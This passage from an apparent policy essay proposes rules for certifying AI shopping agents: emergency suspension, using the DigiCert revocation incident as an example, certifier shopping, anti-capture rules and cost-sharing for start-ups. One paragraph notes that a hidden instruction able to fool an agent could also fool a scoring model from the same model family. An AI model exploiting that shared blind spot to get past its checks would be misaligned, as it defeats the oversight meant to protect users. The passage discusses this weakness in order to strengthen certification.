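This rule is meant to stop a dangerous agent from operating during a legal dispute, and to stop a temporary block from becoming permanent by default. Zhang and Xu likewise want emergency suspensions to have a time limit and logged technical reasons. If the risk is disputed or repairable, they want the maker to get notice and a chance to fix it.

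Website certificates show how difficult fast suspension can be. Companies such as DigiCert issue them so that a browser can confirm it has reached the real website. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had incorrectly checked whether some customers controlled their web addresses, because its system had left out an underscore. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates.

In *DigiCert*, an incident report, Rowley (2024) writes that about 20 hours after DigiCert warned its customers, a US court ordered it not to revoke the certificates of one of them, a health-industry company called Alegeus. Other customers also said they couldn't replace their certificates in time, so DigiCert extended the deadline to five days. It tried to limit the extension to customers with exceptional reasons, but received more claims than its staff could review. DigiCert took five days instead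 of one to revoke 83,267 website certificates.

Alegeus had a reasonable complaint. The mistake was DigiCert's. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains that Alegeus had to coordinate the replacement with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally required it to give them much more than 24 hours' notice. But if every customer could go to court, the 24-hour rule would have little effect. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry group that writes the rules, points out that Alegeus hadn't given the court all the contract documents, and argues that the industry must explain to courts why quick revocation benefits the public. A judge can easily see the harm to a named company and its clients, but not the harm to people who might later fall for a fake website.

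A certifier of agents could face the same problem. Suppose it finds a bug in its own payment test, which 300 agents have passed. It doesn't know whether any of them is unsafe. Suspending all 300 could leave millions of people without a service they rely on, while waiting could expose them to theft.

The certifier can prepare for this in three ways:

- It can decide in advance which users need more time, for example people with disabilities who depend on an agent to order medicine.
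- It can make each certificate depend on several separate checks. A member of Google Chrome's certificate programme suggested this after the DigiCert incident, so that a website that had passed two other checks wouldn't lose its certificate because of a flaw in one. Similarly, an agent with a faulty payment test could keep making small purchases if it had also passed a test of its $20 spending cap.
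- It can have makers agree to emergency suspension when they apply. This won't always stop a lawsuit, since DigiCert's terms also allowed revocation.

Holding the hearing after the suspension reduces the conflict with fairness but doesn't remove it. A 72-hour block over the busiest shopping weekend of the year could ruin a start-up, even if a reviewer clears its agent on Monday. The platform should pay for the loss if its logged evidence gave no reasonable ground for suspicion. But if it had to pay for every suspension that turned out to be unnecessary, its security staff might hesitate during a real attack.

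### How makers shop for a lenient certifier

When several bodies can issue the same certificate, an agent's maker can apply to the one most likely to approve the agent, a practice called certifier shopping. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

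A more recent case may involve the security certificates that software companies show their customers. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of fabricating evidence for such certificates and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without checking them. A maker with an unsafe agent would look for the kind of service alleged here.

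*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses the choice of certifier mathematically. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, a tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt the product or pay for it. The owner of an attractive product can choose a friendlier certifier because users need less persuasion. For agents, this means a famous company could use a lenient certifier, while an unknown start-up would need a strict one to win users' trust.

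Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation often fails to improve on these private choices and can make matters worse. This is a serious objection to regulating certifiers whose approval users are free to ignore, but a much weaker one when a law obliges platforms to accept every recognised certificate. A strict certifier's approval then gives an agent access to no more platforms than a lenient one's, so makers have much less reason to choose the strict one.

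Shopping can work even if every certifier is honest. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 10% chance of passing any one certifier's test by luck. If its maker applies to five certifiers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Stricter supervision of each certifier wouldn't solve this. The certifiers need to know about earlier failures, and a maker that has failed should have to show what it changed before it tries again.

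### Rules against capture

The table sets out seven rules that make it harder for makers or platforms to influence a certifier.

| Suggested wording | Failure it prevents | Cost | Hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public fund assigns a qualified certifier at random. The maker may object only to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. | Certifier shopping | Some makers get a slower tester | Only two certifiers can test payments, and one also works for a rival |
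| Makers pay into the fund on a published scale. The fund pays certifiers for finished work, whatever the result. | Pressure from paying clients | A new body to run and audit | The fund runs short and cuts its rates below the cost of a proper test |
| No maker or platform supplies more than 15% of a certifier's yearly revenue. | Dependence on a large client | Fewer certifiers can qualify | A new certifier's first client supplies all its revenue |
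| For a year after a test, the lead tester may not work for the company she tested. She also may not test an employer she left less than a year ago. | Leniency in the hope of a job, or loyalty to old colleagues | Certifiers find it harder to recruit | The best expert on payment attacks left the maker three months ago |
| Another certifier repeats a random 10% of tests without warning. | Careless or invented results | About 10% more testing | The maker has changed the model since the first test |
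| A public register shows every certificate's scope, version, tester and suspensions. Certifiers can also see failed applications. | Fake certificates and hidden failures | Staff must keep it current | A start-up fails once, repairs its agent and fears that the record will leak |
| A certifier pays for losses that its gross negligence made possible, and carries insurance for this. | Approval without real checks | Higher fees, and caution about unfamiliar agents | An agent passes a careful test and then falls for an attack nobody knew |

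Assignment and pooled fees are the most important rules because they prevent the maker from rewarding a lenient certifier. Together with repeat checks, they worked well in the Gujarat trial. Kalkar and colleagues suggest how a pooled fund could work for AI. A committee with no voting members from the companies would choose among certifiers, considering competence first and then price. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The fund would pay the certifier when it reached agreed stages, such as handing over its evidence.

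They also don't want certifiers to earn more for finding more failures, since that would only reverse the bias. A bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, avoids this problem.

The revenue limit is a weaker tool, but it becomes useful if makers keep choosing their own certifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that other professions typically set a benchmark for one client's share of a firm's yearly fees, at 10% or 15%. At 15%, a certifier needs at least seven clients, whereas the AI AGENT Act draft would accept a certifier with two clients that pay equal fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that these benchmarks suit auditors of the largest AI developers, because there are so few such developers. Shopping agents have many more makers, so the limit should be easier to meet. A new certifier could have three years to meet it, with more frequent repeat checks until then.

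Limits on changing jobs can also reduce safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that waiting periods restrict careers and could make it harder to recruit evaluators. It adds that excluding everyone with past ties to an AI developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting recent employees work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The expert in the table could then design payment attacks for the test, while someone else decided whether the agent passed.

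Independent funding and staff may not be enough if the certifier uses AI to score its tests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an auditor's tools and the agent they check may run on the same family of models. Such models can fail in the same ways, and they tend to favor their own outputs. A hidden instruction that fools the agent might also fool the model that scores it. The certifier should use a different model family for scoring, have people check a sample of the results, and name the models in the public register.

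Zhang and Xu would hold a certifier liable for grossly negligent or corrupt work, for conflicts of interest it failed to manage, and for not updating its standard after a risk became known. They would not hold it liable for every harmful agent it approved. A certifier with that much liability would probably reject anything unfamiliar. The limit will sometimes be hard to apply. If researchers publish a new attack on Monday and the certifier approves a vulnerable agent on Wednesday, a court would have to decide whether two days was long enough to update the test.

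A public authority has to enforce these rules, and parts of the US are starting to build one. California passed SB 813 in September 2026, a year after the bill stalled. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a state agency will designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But SB 813 doesn't require developers to have their systems evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues also don't mention the law assigning certifiers or pooling fees, so a developer could probably still look for the most lenient organisation on the state's list.

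### Keeping small developers in

Each of these rules costs money, which burdens start-ups most. A costly standard is useful when it keeps out makers that can't build a safe agent, but harmful when the expense comes from paperwork, because a start-up with a safe agent may then stay out too. Zhang and Xu warn that a needlessly costly or opaque standard becomes a barrier to entry.

The price of a thorough audit could easily become such a barrier. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that even its lightest audit of a leading AI developer, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A shopping agent should need far less auditing, but most start-ups still couldn't afford an audit with full access to their staff and systems.

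Pooled fees can solve much of this problem. Suppose 500 agents together place two billion orders a year, and each needs a certificate that costs $40,000. A fee of one cent per order would cover the total of $20 million. A start-up with 100,000 orders would pay $1,000, and a company with 500 million would pay $5 million. The large company would object that it was paying for its competitors' tests, but it would still gain, because one unsafe agent could make shops and customers wary of all agents.

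Low fees would let developers keep reapplying in the hope of a lucky pass. The fund could charge the full cost from the third attempt within a year. An honest start-up could still fix its agent and reapply once at the low fee.

Insurance and compliance bonds can exclude small makers in the same way. Zhang and Xu suggest them for high-risk agents, but a fixed bond of $1 million would stop most start-ups. The amount should depend on how much the agent could lose. If an agent has 1,000 customers and each has given it a payment token capped at $20, it can spend at most $20,000 before they renew the tokens. A $20,000 bond would cover that, and the bond could grow as the start-up gained customers or raised the cap.

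The pass mark should be the same for every maker, because a customer who loses money to an agent is no better off if its maker is a small company. A start-up that can't yet meet the standard for payments could begin with a cheaper certificate that doesn't cover payments.
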